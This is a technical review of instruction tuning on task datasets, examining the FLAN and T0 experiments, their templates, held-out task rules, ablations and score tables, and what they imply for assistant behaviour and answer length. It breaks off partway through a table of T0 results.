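# Instruction tuning on task datasets, from FLAN and T0 onward: zero-shot generalisation, assistant behaviour and answer length

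## Background: fine-tuning a language model on tasks written as instructions

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow requests written in ordinary language. Developers take a model that has only learned to predict text and train it further on many pairs of a request and a suitable response. In 2021, two groups built such pairs from existing datasets for tasks such as translation, summarisation and deciding whether a film review is favourable. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google introduced their model, FLAN, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. A little later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) described T0, a smaller model produced by an open collaboration called BigScience, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Both models improved on kinds of task that their fine-tuning had left out, and accounts of the origins of chat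 assistants often start with them.

### What a base model does with a question

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers adjust the model so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and its training objective does not include answering questions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test reasoning, argue that a base model produces a statistically likely continuation and that any correctness is incidental. Their example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then explains the mistake. A model trained on such books may well continue a question with a wrong option and a note on why it is wrong, which is a good continuation by the standard of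 its training.

A base model can also follow a question with more questions. Worksheets and exam papers list questions one after another, so another question is sometimes more likely than an answer. Users learned to get round this by typing the opening of the document they wanted. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants an essay and types its first words instead of asking for it.

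When Wei and colleagues asked LaMDA-PT, the 137-billion-parameter base model from which they made FLAN, to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued in English about the dog running after the cat. With plain instructions, it scored near zero on most tasks that call for written output. Base models still do not reliably follow a bare instruction, so the experiments in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) included three solved examples before each test question.

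Since 2021, however, the word "base" has been used more loosely. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between the bulk of pre-training and the later fine-tuning, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models get instruction data during this stage. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent Japanese model series, describes a mid-training mixture of ordinary text and instruction-response pairs for dialogue, reasoning, mathematics and code. Older models were also trained on some material of this kind. Sanh and colleagues point out that some web pages consist of trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect training data for question answering, and they suspected that such pages explain much of what base models can do without fine-tuning. A base model has therefore been trained on less instruction data than its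 tuned version, rather than none, and for recent base models the amount may be considerable.

### The loss, and how an answer ends

Instruction tuning is one form of supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on example inputs paired with the outputs that the model should give. The output in each pair is the target. The training procedure still consists of predicting the next token, and the main change is in which tokens count. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in a form equivalent to this:

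$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \in Y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ in the whole sequence, request and response together; $t_{<j}$ is everything before it; $p_\theta$ is the probability assigned by the model with weights $\theta$; and $Y$ is the set of target tokens. Setting every $m_j$ to 1 gives the ordinary pre-training loss. The mask keeps the request as context but excludes the prediction of its tokens from the loss. At each target position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens rather than its own predictions, which is called teacher forcing.

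Suppose the request is to translate "The dog runs" into French, the target is "Le chien court" followed by an end symbol, and each word is one token. The loss is calculated only on the target tokens, not on the words of the request. If the model gives the four target tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.92, or about 1.94. Nearly half of it comes from the end symbol, which has the lowest probability.

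That closing symbol is the end-of-sequence token. Wang and colleagues append one to every response in their training data, and when the tuned model emits it, the software stops generating. Because the token belongs to the target, the loss covers it, and a model learns where to stop in the same way that it learns what to write. (How far this fixes the length of later answers is a matter for the mathematics of stopping.)

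Not every experiment implements the mask this way. T0 has an encoder that takes in the request and a decoder that produces the target, so it is never trained to generate the input, as Sanh and colleagues note. FLAN is a single decoder, and Wei and colleagues don't mention a mask when they describe its training.

### One item as three prompts

An appendix to the FLAN paper shows one test item written in three styles. The item tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The premise (A) is "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson", and the hypothesis (B) is "It's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties".

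| Style | Prompt |
|---|---|
| T5 | cb hypothesis: A premise: B |
| GPT-3 | A question: B true, false, or neither? answer: |
| FLAN | Premise: A Hypothesis: B Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |

(The T5 line labels the two sentences the opposite way from the FLAN line. That looks like a slip in the appendix, and nothing here depends on it.)

T5 is a Google model from 2019, and "cb" is short for CommitmentBank, the dataset the item comes from. The prefix works as a tag. After training on enough CommitmentBank examples, the model responds to the tag with the right kind of label, but the tag is useless to a model that has never seen it. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* and found that changing the exact wording of a prefix had limited impact, as one would expect of a tag.

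The GPT-3 prompt, written for OpenAI's 2020 base model GPT-3, imitates a page from a quiz, so that one of the three offered words is the natural continuation after "answer:". This requires no further training, but the prompt's writer has to know what sort of document to imitate. The FLAN prompt is roughly how one would ask a person. Base models do badly with it, so Wei and colleagues tested untuned LaMDA-PT with GPT-3's prompts and FLAN with their own. This is fair to the base model, but both the prompt and the model differ between the two sets of scores.

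### Datasets, templates and held-out tasks

CommitmentBank is a typical task dataset, meaning a collection built for one language-processing task with a fixed form of answer. Each row has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. Researchers turn rows into instructions by writing templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for the fields. One template from Sanh and colleagues reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and a second pattern converts the labels 0, 1 and 2 into the target answers "yes", "maybe" and "no". Ten templates give ten wordings of the same row but do little to vary the answer, which for a classification dataset remains a word or a short phrase. The FLAN and T0 groups both also wrote some templates that reverse a task, such as one that asks for a film review of a given sentiment.

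A held-out task is a type of task whose datasets are all kept out of fine-tuning so that researchers can test the model on it afterwards. Some earlier work counted a dataset as unseen if that particular dataset was absent from training, even if similar datasets were included. Wei and colleagues set a stricter rule, under which an inference dataset counts as unseen only if the model trained on no inference datasets. Researchers still have to decide where one type ends and the next begins, and Sanh and colleagues call the categories fuzzy and grouping by task an imperfect heuristic. The two groups drew the boundaries differently. The FLAN team treated commonsense reasoning as a task of its own, while the T0 team thought commonsense datasets too varied for that, since they range from grade-school science to US cultural norms.

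In zero-shot testing, the model is given only an instruction. In few-shot testing, the prompt also contains a few solved examples, and the model's weights do not change. A base model can score much higher with examples. On English-to-French translation, LaMDA-PT's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 11.2 zero-shot and 31.5 with five examples.

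Where a task has a fixed list of possible answers $C$, researchers often do not let the model write anything. In rank classification they compute how probable the model finds each listed answer $y$ after the prompt $x$ and take the most probable as its choice:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Sanh and colleagues scored T0 in this way on tests with fixed options, without correcting for length. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower. Wei and colleagues raise a different concern, that the probability of a "yes" answer may be spread over many ways of saying yes, leaving the bare word with a low probability. They therefore listed the permitted answers at the end of each classification prompt. A more basic limitation for studying assistants is that rank classification does not show what the model would have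 written freely, including whether it would have stopped after one word or continued for a page.

### Unseen tasks, instructions and assistants

Writers often use "instruction following" to mean three different abilities, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Doing an unseen task means producing the right output for a kind of task absent from the fine-tuning. A model can do this without being given an instruction. LaMDA-PT's translation score nearly tripled when it had five examples to imitate, so the base model already had much of the ability, and the zero-shot prompt had not brought it out.

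Obeying an instruction is more specific, because the output has to change with what the instruction says, including what it says about form. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, asks for a bare number or place name so that software can mark the answers. It reports that base models shown five solved examples kept to this form much better than chat models did. A chat model told to give only the year of Francisco Franco's birth might reply in a full sentence. The comparison isn't clean, since the base models were shown the required form as well as told to use it. But it does show that a model can have an assistant's manner and still disregard a plain instruction.

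Behaving as an assistant means treating whatever a person types as a request and responding helpfully in a suitable form. This includes open-ended requests, such as for advice or a story, which have no single correct answer and no fixed answer form. Doing well on task benchmarks does not guarantee this behaviour. Wang and colleagues tuned copies of one 13-billion-parameter base model on a dozen datasets. The copy tuned on a later version of the FLAN collection scored 50.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the copy tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that chatbot users had posted, scored 49.3%. GPT-4 compared their answers to open-ended requests with those of an older OpenAI model. It preferred the FLAN copy's answers 3.2% of the time and the ShareGPT copy's 70.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured long and varied answers, so the true gap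 in helpfulness is probably smaller, though the bias would have to be very large to explain all of it.

### Two lines of work

FLAN and T0 were trained by multitask learning, in which one model learns many tasks together. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) recast ten tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis, as questions about a passage of text, and trained a single network on all ten. They hoped that describing tasks in words would let a model generalise to completely new ones. Their network reached 62% on an inference dataset it had not trained on, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. However, the ten tasks included another inference dataset, so inference would not count as an unseen task under the rule that Wei and colleagues later adopted. The network also had no pre-training on large amounts of unlabelled text.

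T5 provided pre-trained models of up to 11 billion parameters and a format in which every task's input and output are text. For classification, the target was a single word such as "entailment". Raffel and colleagues wanted models that did well after fine-tuning on a given task, and said that zero-shot learning was not their focus.

Researchers then turned to tasks outside the training set, in work that Wei and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues both describe. In 2020, Khashabi and colleagues trained UnifiedQA on 20 question-answering datasets in one prompt format, and it did well on question-answering datasets outside the mixture. Three papers followed in April 2021. For Natural Instructions, Mishra and colleagues made 61 narrow tasks from the directions that dataset builders had written for their crowdworkers. BART, a small model tuned on these instructions together with solved examples,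 improved on tasks it had not seen. In CrossFit, Ye and colleagues obtained a similar few-shot gain with less emphasis on instructions. Zhong and colleagues phrased 43 classification tasks as yes-or-no questions and tested zero-shot on others, a method they called meta-tuning. Most of the ingredients of FLAN had therefore been published before it. Wei and colleagues mainly added a model about a thousand times the size of BART, a wider range of tasks, and the strict rule on what counts as unseen.

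The other line of work started from what people want in a response. Human annotators write demonstrations of good answers, or they compare answers and mark the better one. Preference training uses these comparisons, with each item made up of a request, a preferred response and a rejected one. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the two responses. The best-known early result is OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which combined demonstrations with preferences. Human raters preferred its outputs to GPT-3's. This approach needs no task dataset, and the form of the answers depends on what the annotators liked.

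By 2023 the term "instruction tuning" covered both lines of work. Wang and colleagues define it to include both supervised training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning from feedback. Two years later, Chan and colleagues describe a standard pipeline with an instruction-tuning stage, for which they cite the FLAN paper, and a preference stage, for which they cite InstructGPT. Their example of instruction-tuning data asks for university statistics explained as if to a child, and the response opens in a chatty voice with a bag of coloured candies. The stage keeps FLAN's name and the general form of its training, but a template applied to an inference dataset would be unlikely to produce data of this kind.

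The usual claim about the origin of assistants is that fine-tuning on task datasets written as instructions taught language models to follow instructions in general, and that assistants grew out of this ability, with preference training as a later refinement. The weaker claim, that the FLAN and T0 experiments supplied a method and a vocabulary, is hard to dispute. The causal claim is more interesting, and it can be tested. If it is true, a model tuned on task datasets alone should handle open-ended requests well, and removing those datasets from a larger training mixture should produce a worse assistant. The meaning of the instructions should also matter during training. Sanh and colleagues took no position on this because other researchers had already questioned whether models use the meaning of prompts.

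If task datasets did shape assistants, they may also have had a less welcome effect on answer length. Their targets are mostly short, so the end-of-sequence token comes early. Training on such targets could lower a model's default response length, meaning the length of its answer when the request doesn't specify one. Completeness, meaning the inclusion of everything the request needs, is a separate question, because a one-line answer can be complete and a much longer one can still omit something necessary.

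## FLAN: 62 datasets rewritten as instructions and tested on task types left out

If instruction tuning is to explain assistant behaviour, it must at least improve a model on types of task that were not in the tuning data. FLAN was an early test of this on a very large model.

### The training mixture

Google pre-trained the base model, LaMDA-PT, on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages (some containing code), dialogue and Wikipedia articles, about 90% in English. Unlike LaMDA, the related chat model, it was not fine-tuned for conversation. But its pre-training text included dialogue, so any conversational manner in FLAN could have come from pre-training rather than from the task datasets.

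Wei and colleagues gathered 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task.

| Cluster | Datasets | Usual target |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 11 | a summary or headline |
| Translation | 8 | a translated sentence |
| Natural language inference | 7 | yes, no or "it's impossible to say" |
| Miscellaneous | 7 | varies |
| Reading comprehension | 5 | yes or no, or a short phrase |
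| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | one of the listed options |
| Sentiment | 4 | a label |
| Paraphrase | 4 | yes or no |
| Data to text | 4 | a description in prose |
| Closed-book question answering | 3 | a listed option or a short phrase |
| Coreference (what a word refers to) | 3 | one of the listed options |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | 2 | one of the listed options |

The 23 summarisation, translation and data-to-text datasets require answers in running text. Most of the others require a label, a listed option or a few words.

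The team wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task. They did not share templates across a cluster because datasets of the same type differ in detail, as when one sentiment dataset contains film reviews and another contains Yelp reviews. During fine-tuning, each example used a randomly chosen template from its dataset's set. Classification prompts listed the permitted answers after the word OPTIONS.

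The datasets differ enormously in size. Some translation datasets have more than ten million examples, while CommitmentBank has 250, so sampling in proportion to size would give at least 40,000 translation examples for every one from CommitmentBank. The team first cut each dataset to at most 30,000 examples. They then sampled dataset $i$, with $n_i$ examples, at the rate

$$w_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\,3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\,3000)}$$

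The first limit reduces the ratio to 120 to 1, and the second reduces it to 12 to 1. Examples beyond the first 3,000 add variety to a dataset but don't increase its weight. A cluster's weight therefore depends mainly on how many datasets it has, and summarisation makes up roughly a fifth of the full mixture.

### Fine-tuning and the held-out clusters

Fine-tuning ran for 30,000 steps with 8,192 tokens in each batch. That comes to about 246 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the amount of pre-training text, and it took around 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. The team limited inputs to 1,024 tokens and targets to 256. (The limit on targets may have affected the length of FLAN's answers, a question that later experiments on training length address more directly.)

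Because of their strict rule on unseen tasks, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of LaMDA-PT for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" in the results refers to several models with slightly different training data. They also left some related clusters out of training. They trained the copy tested on inference without paraphrase datasets, because two sentences that paraphrase each other also entail each other. They trained the copy tested on reading comprehension with commonsense without the ordinary reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning clusters.

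The team tested each copy with up to ten templates. They reported the mean score across templates to estimate how the model would do with a typical instruction. They also reported the test score of the template that had done best on a separate development set.

### Scores against GPT-3 and against the base model

With the best development template, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets. An earlier version of the paper reported 19 because the team had scored TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, on a different set of questions from the one OpenAI used. FLAN came out ahead on TriviaQA once they matched the questions. Choosing the best template added only one win, on the coreference dataset Winogrande, and FLAN still beats GPT-3 on 19 datasets when its scores are averaged across templates. FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, beat GPT-3 on only six of the 25 before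 fine-tuning, so a better base model doesn't explain the result.

FLAN failed to beat GPT-3 on five datasets. All five belong to a group of seven commonsense reasoning and coreference datasets, which mostly ask for the best completion of a sentence or passage. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of the seven, two of them by less than one point. On ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a news passage with a name, the score fell from 87.8% for the base model to 67.8% for FLAN.

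Wei and colleagues explain that pre-training already teaches a model to choose a likely continuation, so an instruction is largely redundant. This accounts for a lack of improvement better than for a loss of 20 points. StoryCloze, which asks for the next sentence of a story, doesn't fit the explanation well either, because FLAN raised the score from 79.5% to 92.2%. The list of options lowered FLAN's scores on five of the seven datasets, and for those five the team dropped the list and ranked the possible endings by probability.

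Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, a post on Google's research blog, report that FLAN improved on its base model, LaMDA-PT, on all but four of the 25 datasets. The mean scores in the final paper show a fifth exception, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, on which LaMDA-PT scored 81.0% and FLAN 80.2%. On most datasets, FLAN still did worse than models trained for that dataset. On RTE, an inference dataset, its mean score was 78.3%, compared with 92.5% for a fine-tuned T5.

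### New skill, or knowing what output is wanted

An improvement on an unseen task could mean that the model has learned a skill, or that it now produces the kind of output the test requires. The published scores allow a rough comparison, because solved examples in a prompt also show what output is wanted. FLAN's scores are means across templates. Rouge-1 measures the overlap in single words between an output and a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

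| Dataset and measure | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, Rouge-1 | 3.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| WebNLG, Rouge-1 | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 68.5 |
| English to French, BLEU | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| TriviaQA, % exact match | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 |
| SST-2, % correct | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| ANLI round 1, % correct | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 |
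| OpenBookQA, % correct | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | 77.2 |

Where examples help the base model, one can calculate how much of that help FLAN got from an instruction alone:

$$r = \frac{F_0 - B_0}{B_k - B_0}$$

Here $B_0$ and $B_k$ are the base model's scores with no examples and with $k$ examples, and $F_0$ is FLAN's zero-shot score. The ratio is 0.96 on CommonGen (writing a sentence with given words), 1.07 on translation into French, 1.00 on TriviaQA and 1.01 on SST-2 (classifying film-review sentences by sentiment), but 0.67 on WebNLG (describing structured data).

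As with translation, LaMDA-PT must already have been able to write the sentences CommonGen requires, and its score of 3.9 mostly reflects output of the wrong kind. Part of the problem may have been that the model kept writing after it had answered. Extra text after a translation lowers BLEU, but Wei and colleagues don't report how often this happened. For two reading datasets, they put answers in curly brackets because it was otherwise unclear where an answer ended.

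The last column supports the same interpretation. Its scores come from a version of FLAN tuned on prompts with up to 16 solved examples. When both models are given examples, FLAN and the base model score almost the same on CommonGen and WebNLG, even though FLAN's prompts had more examples. On these tasks, the fine-tuning seems to have done little more than teach the model what to write.

The results look different for inference and multiple-choice questions. Adding examples to the prompt did not improve the base model, LaMDA-PT, on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult inference items, whereas FLAN scored eight points higher. On OpenBookQA, which has science questions with four options, FLAN scored almost 27 points more than LaMDA-PT did with examples. Instruction tuning may have taught FLAN a new skill, such as weighing a statement against a text. However, FLAN's prompts listed the four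 answers, and Wei and colleagues give no score for LaMDA-PT with the same list, so the list may explain part of the OpenBookQA gain.

Few-shot prompting can also underestimate a base model. On CommitmentBank, adding examples to the prompt lowered LaMDA-PT's score from 42.9% to 34.8% but raised GPT-3's from 46.4% to 82.1%. GPT-3 had 32 examples, while LaMDA-PT had at most ten and its whole prompt had to fit into 1,024 tokens.

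Wei and colleagues also gave the base model much more information about each task, through prompt tuning. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of numerical vectors, here ten, to place before each input. They applied it to the base model and FLAN on eight datasets, using copies of FLAN that had not been trained on the relevant cluster. With 32 training examples per dataset, the base model averaged 63.8 across the eight datasets and FLAN averaged 78.1. With the full training sets, the averages were 79.2 and 87.4.

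The gap shrinks when the base model has more chance to learn the form of the answer, as one would expect if form was part of the problem. The remaining eight points probably reflect something more than form, but this isn't conclusive, because ten vectors can teach a model only a limited amount about a task.

FLAN's ability to do its tasks should not be credited to fine-tuning alone. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, summarises an earlier experiment of the same general kind, the meta-tuning of a T5 model with 0.77 billion parameters. Performance collapsed when the fine-tuning started from random weights, and the newsletter infers that the pre-trained model already contained the relevant information. That inference goes a little too far, because a network with random weights has not learned English and would fail whether or not pre-training had supplied the specific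 knowledge.

### Changing the mixture and the size of the model

Wei and colleagues also ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time. In the first, they held out inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, and added the remaining clusters to the training data in order of size.

| Clusters in fine-tuning | Datasets | Mean held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 11 | 49.9 |
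| + translation | 20 | 55.0 |
| + reading comprehension | 26 | 59.3 |
| + sentiment | 30 | 59.2 |
| + data to text | 34 | 60.8 |
| + coreference | 37 | 61.9 |
| + one further small cluster | 39 | 63.5 |

The score was still rising at the end, which the team took as a sign that more clusters would help. They acknowledge that the table can't show which clusters matter most, because they tried only one order. Sentiment added nothing as the fourth cluster, but it might have helped as the first. Adding clusters also added datasets, so the team tested the effect of datasets separately by keeping seven clusters and comparing one dataset per cluster with up to four. The larger number improved the held-out average by almost 10%.

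The FLAN team wrote ten templates per dataset to stop the model from fitting too closely to one wording. Using ten templates instead of one had a very small effect with one dataset per cluster and no effect with four. The team suggests that a model of this size may not easily overfit to a single task. Sanh and colleagues, by contrast, found that T0 improved with more varied prompts.

In the ablation with the most surprising result, the team fine-tuned models with 0.4, 2, 8, 68 and 137 billion parameters and tested them on 13 held-out datasets. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models but made the three smallest worse than their untuned versions. All five improved on the tasks they were trained on, so the small models had learned something from the fine-tuning.

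Wei and colleagues suggest that learning around 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions. No experiment in the paper tests this. Overtraining is another possible explanation. They describe a single training schedule of 30,000 steps for all their models, and they evaluated the final checkpoint. In the meta-tuning experiment, according to the Alignment Newsletter, the small T5 model did generalise to new datasets, but its performance fell when training went on too long.

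That model only answered yes-or-no questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, its result casts doubt on a general minimum model size, and T0 improved on held-out tasks with 11 billion parameters. The safer conclusion is that this recipe harmed decoder models of 8 billion parameters and below.

### Removing the instructions

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned two other kinds of model to check whether the gains came from training on many tasks alone. One was trained on only inputs and targets, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. The other was trained with the task and dataset named before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table also includes LaMDA-PT's averages on the same datasets, calculated from its individual scores with GPT-3's prompts.

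| Fine-tuning input | Test prompt | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LaMDA-PT) | GPT-3 style | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| Bare input | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Label | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Label | Label | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Instruction (FLAN) | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

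Wei and colleagues conclude that training with instructions is crucial for performance on unseen tasks. The mean scores support this: FLAN scored 18 points higher than the model trained on inputs without instructions or labels, and about 8 points higher than the models trained with labels identifying the task. Multitask training without instructions or labels left the mean score about the same as the base model's.

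Labels alone, however, produced about half of FLAN's 16.7-point improvement over the base model's mean. A label such as the one for translation is itself a terse instruction, so this ablation compares full sentences with short tags rather than instructions with no instructions.

On inference, the label model scored higher than the model given full instructions, at 60.2 to 56.2. The team attributes most of this gap to CommitmentBank, whose test set has only 56 items and on which the label model scored 83.9%. Without CommitmentBank, both averages are about 54. Full instructions therefore made no visible difference to inference, the cluster that the team used to illustrate the method. They helped with reading comprehension, closed-book questions and translation.

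The model fine-tuned with labels and then tested with ordinary instructions is perhaps the most informative. Its fine-tuning data contained no sentence-long instructions, apart from any already in the datasets. Yet it averaged 25.9 BLEU on translation when given plain-sentence instructions, which was better than it did with labels. Untuned LaMDA-PT had scored near zero on most written tasks with such prompts. Apparently, pre-training had given the model much of what it needed to interpret instructions, and fine-tuning on labelled tasks was enough to make it follow them.

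### Weak points in the tests

The rule for unseen tasks is strict, but how strict depends on how the datasets are grouped into clusters. Wei and colleagues concede that the grouping is partly subjective, noting that sentiment analysis could count as a kind of reading comprehension. Their appendix shows a closer overlap, between inference and reading comprehension. A prompt for RTE, an inference dataset, gives a passage and asks "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that" a certain statement holds, with yes and no as the options. A prompt for BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset, also gives a passage, begins its question with "Can we conclude that", and offers the same options.

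For the inference test, the team removed paraphrase datasets from the training data but kept reading comprehension. FLAN had therefore already been trained to judge a claim against a passage, in nearly the same wording as the test. The result still shows transfer between datasets built for different purposes, but the training and test tasks were more alike than the phrase "unseen task type" suggests.

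The team also checked whether test items had appeared in the pre-training text. They marked an item as overlapping if it shared a sequence of roughly 13 words with that text, and compared scores on the remaining "clean" items with scores on the whole set. Some datasets had very high overlap. In ANLI round 1, only 14 of 1,000 items were clean, though nearly all the overlaps were in the Wikipedia passages rather than in the statements to judge. Across all the datasets, scores were not consistently lower on the clean items.

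For some datasets, however, the scores in this check are far from the main results. FLAN scored 23.7% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, against 80.9% in the main results, and 4.6% on ReCoRD against 67.8%. Wei and colleagues say that the two sets of scores differ slightly because the check used one template per dataset. The PIQA score is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring method probably differed as well. PIQA and ReCoRD are also the two datasets the team marked as possibly affected by overlap. Such overlap matters more when comparing FLAN with GPT-3 than with LaMDA-PT, which had the same pre-training text as FLAN.

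The base model's prompts are a bigger problem for measuring the gain. OpenAI had optimised them for GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues did not adapt them to LaMDA-PT. Better prompts might have raised its zero-shot scores and made the improvement from fine-tuning look smaller. The ablations with labels and bare inputs avoid this problem where all the models were tested with the same instructions. They show a smaller but still clear advantage for training on instructions.

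For the question of assistants, the study's main limitation is its narrow evaluation. Summarisation was the largest cluster in the mixture, but the team left it out of the evaluation because most of the articles were too long for a 1,024-token input. The longest outputs they scored were translations and short descriptions of data. Their instructions were typically a single sentence and described well-known tasks. Bosma and Wei nevertheless write that the model "becomes good at following instructions in general", a much broader claim than the scores support.

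Open-ended requests, such as those for recommendations or a story about a carrot, appear only as examples in an appendix, with no ratings or comparison with the base model. To get the story, the team sampled sixteen outputs with a minimum length of 150 and chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Because the minimum prevented FLAN from stopping sooner, the example doesn't show how long its story would otherwise have been.

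The same appendix includes some failures. FLAN could not return the second word of a sentence. When told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead of answering it, though in another example it did answer in the language requested.

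## T0: a smaller model, more varied prompts and one set of held-out tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could summarise an article or answer questions about a passage. In 2019, OpenAI researchers had suggested that models gain this kind of ability because ordinary text already contains many tasks, so a model that learns to predict a web forum also learns how answers follow questions. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh and colleagues call this implicit multitask learning. They asked whether explicit multitask learning, on datasets built for known tasks, could directly produce the same generalisation in a much smaller model. They also asked whether training on many wordings would make a model less sensitive to how a prompt is phrased.

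### The model and its training data

T0 is a fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters. Google's researchers pre-trained T5 by masked language modelling, in which they cut short stretches out of web text and trained the model to supply the missing words. Filling gaps is unlike answering a request, so Sanh and colleagues started from T5+LM, a version trained on a further 100 billion tokens to predict the next token. They also used T5+LM as their untuned baseline.

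T0's fine-tuning data came from 39 datasets. Eleven contain multiple-choice questions, and eight contain questions whose answers are copied from a given passage. Five each cover sentiment and summarisation, three each cover paraphrase and topic classification, and two each cover closed-book questions and descriptions of structured data. Only the summarisation and description datasets, 7 of the 39, normally require running text as output, compared with 23 of FLAN's 62. Both teams truncated targets at 256 tokens.

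When setting a dataset's sampling weight, FLAN ignored any examples beyond the first 3,000. The T0 team set the limit at 500,000 divided by the number of templates, so large datasets kept much more of their weight. They also trained T0 for much longer, on an estimated 25 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as FLAN's fine-tuning used. This estimate is based on the main run's share of the total training time, which was 27 of 270 hours, and the 250 billion tokens covered by all their runs.

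The team made three other versions. T0 (3B) was trained on the same data but has only 3 billion parameters. T0+ adds ten datasets to the training data, all of which OpenAI had used to test GPT-3, and T0++ adds six more from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

### The Public Pool of Prompts

The templates came from an open call to researchers, and 36 people at 24 institutions in eight countries contributed. By the time of the paper, the collection held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset. The team named it the Public Pool of Prompts (P3) and trained T0 on part of it.

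A prompt had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who did not know the task, but contributors could otherwise be as formal or as inventive as they liked. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes the software and guidelines behind the collection. Bach, Sanh and colleagues encouraged contributors to write five to ten prompts or more for each dataset, including some that changed the task, such as writing a question to fit a given answer. Other contributors reviewed every prompt before it was added to the collection.

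The guidelines allowed much less variety in the target, which was to contain only the answer. Contributors had to move any phrase such as "The answer is" into the input, because Bach and colleagues had found that varying the target's format created needless ambiguity. This is sensible if the aim is to teach a task and score it, but it also means that T0 learned from varied requests paired with uniformly bare answers.

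### Four held-out tasks and every prompt

Unlike FLAN, T0 is a single model. Its training data left out four types of task: natural language inference, coreference resolution, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (here, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). The team held out natural language inference because people can do it without training, and sentence completion because it may be too similar to inference. They also excluded all of GPT-3's test datasets from T0's training data.

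Their rule was looser than FLAN's in one respect, as they kept paraphrase datasets in training when testing inference, whereas the FLAN team removed them. They defend this by noting that one of them read two inference datasets and found almost no entailed sentences that were also paraphrases. Earlier researchers had also found that training first on a paraphrase dataset lowered scores on RTE, one of the two inference datasets. Sanh and colleagues concede that some question-answering datasets may include inference or coreference questions, but they considered it impractical to check them all.

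For each test dataset, the T0 paper reports the median accuracy and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) across all the P3 prompts for the dataset's original task. The best prompt was not selected, because that would have required labelled examples from a task meant to be unseen. For the same reason, T0's final checkpoint was chosen by its scores on the training tasks.

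### Results on the held-out tasks

The table gives accuracy in per cent. It includes means as well as medians because FLAN's published scores are means across templates.

| Dataset | Guessing | T5+LM, median | T0 (3B), median | T0, median | T0, mean | FLAN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 | 43.6 | 47.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 43.9 |
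| ANLI round 3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
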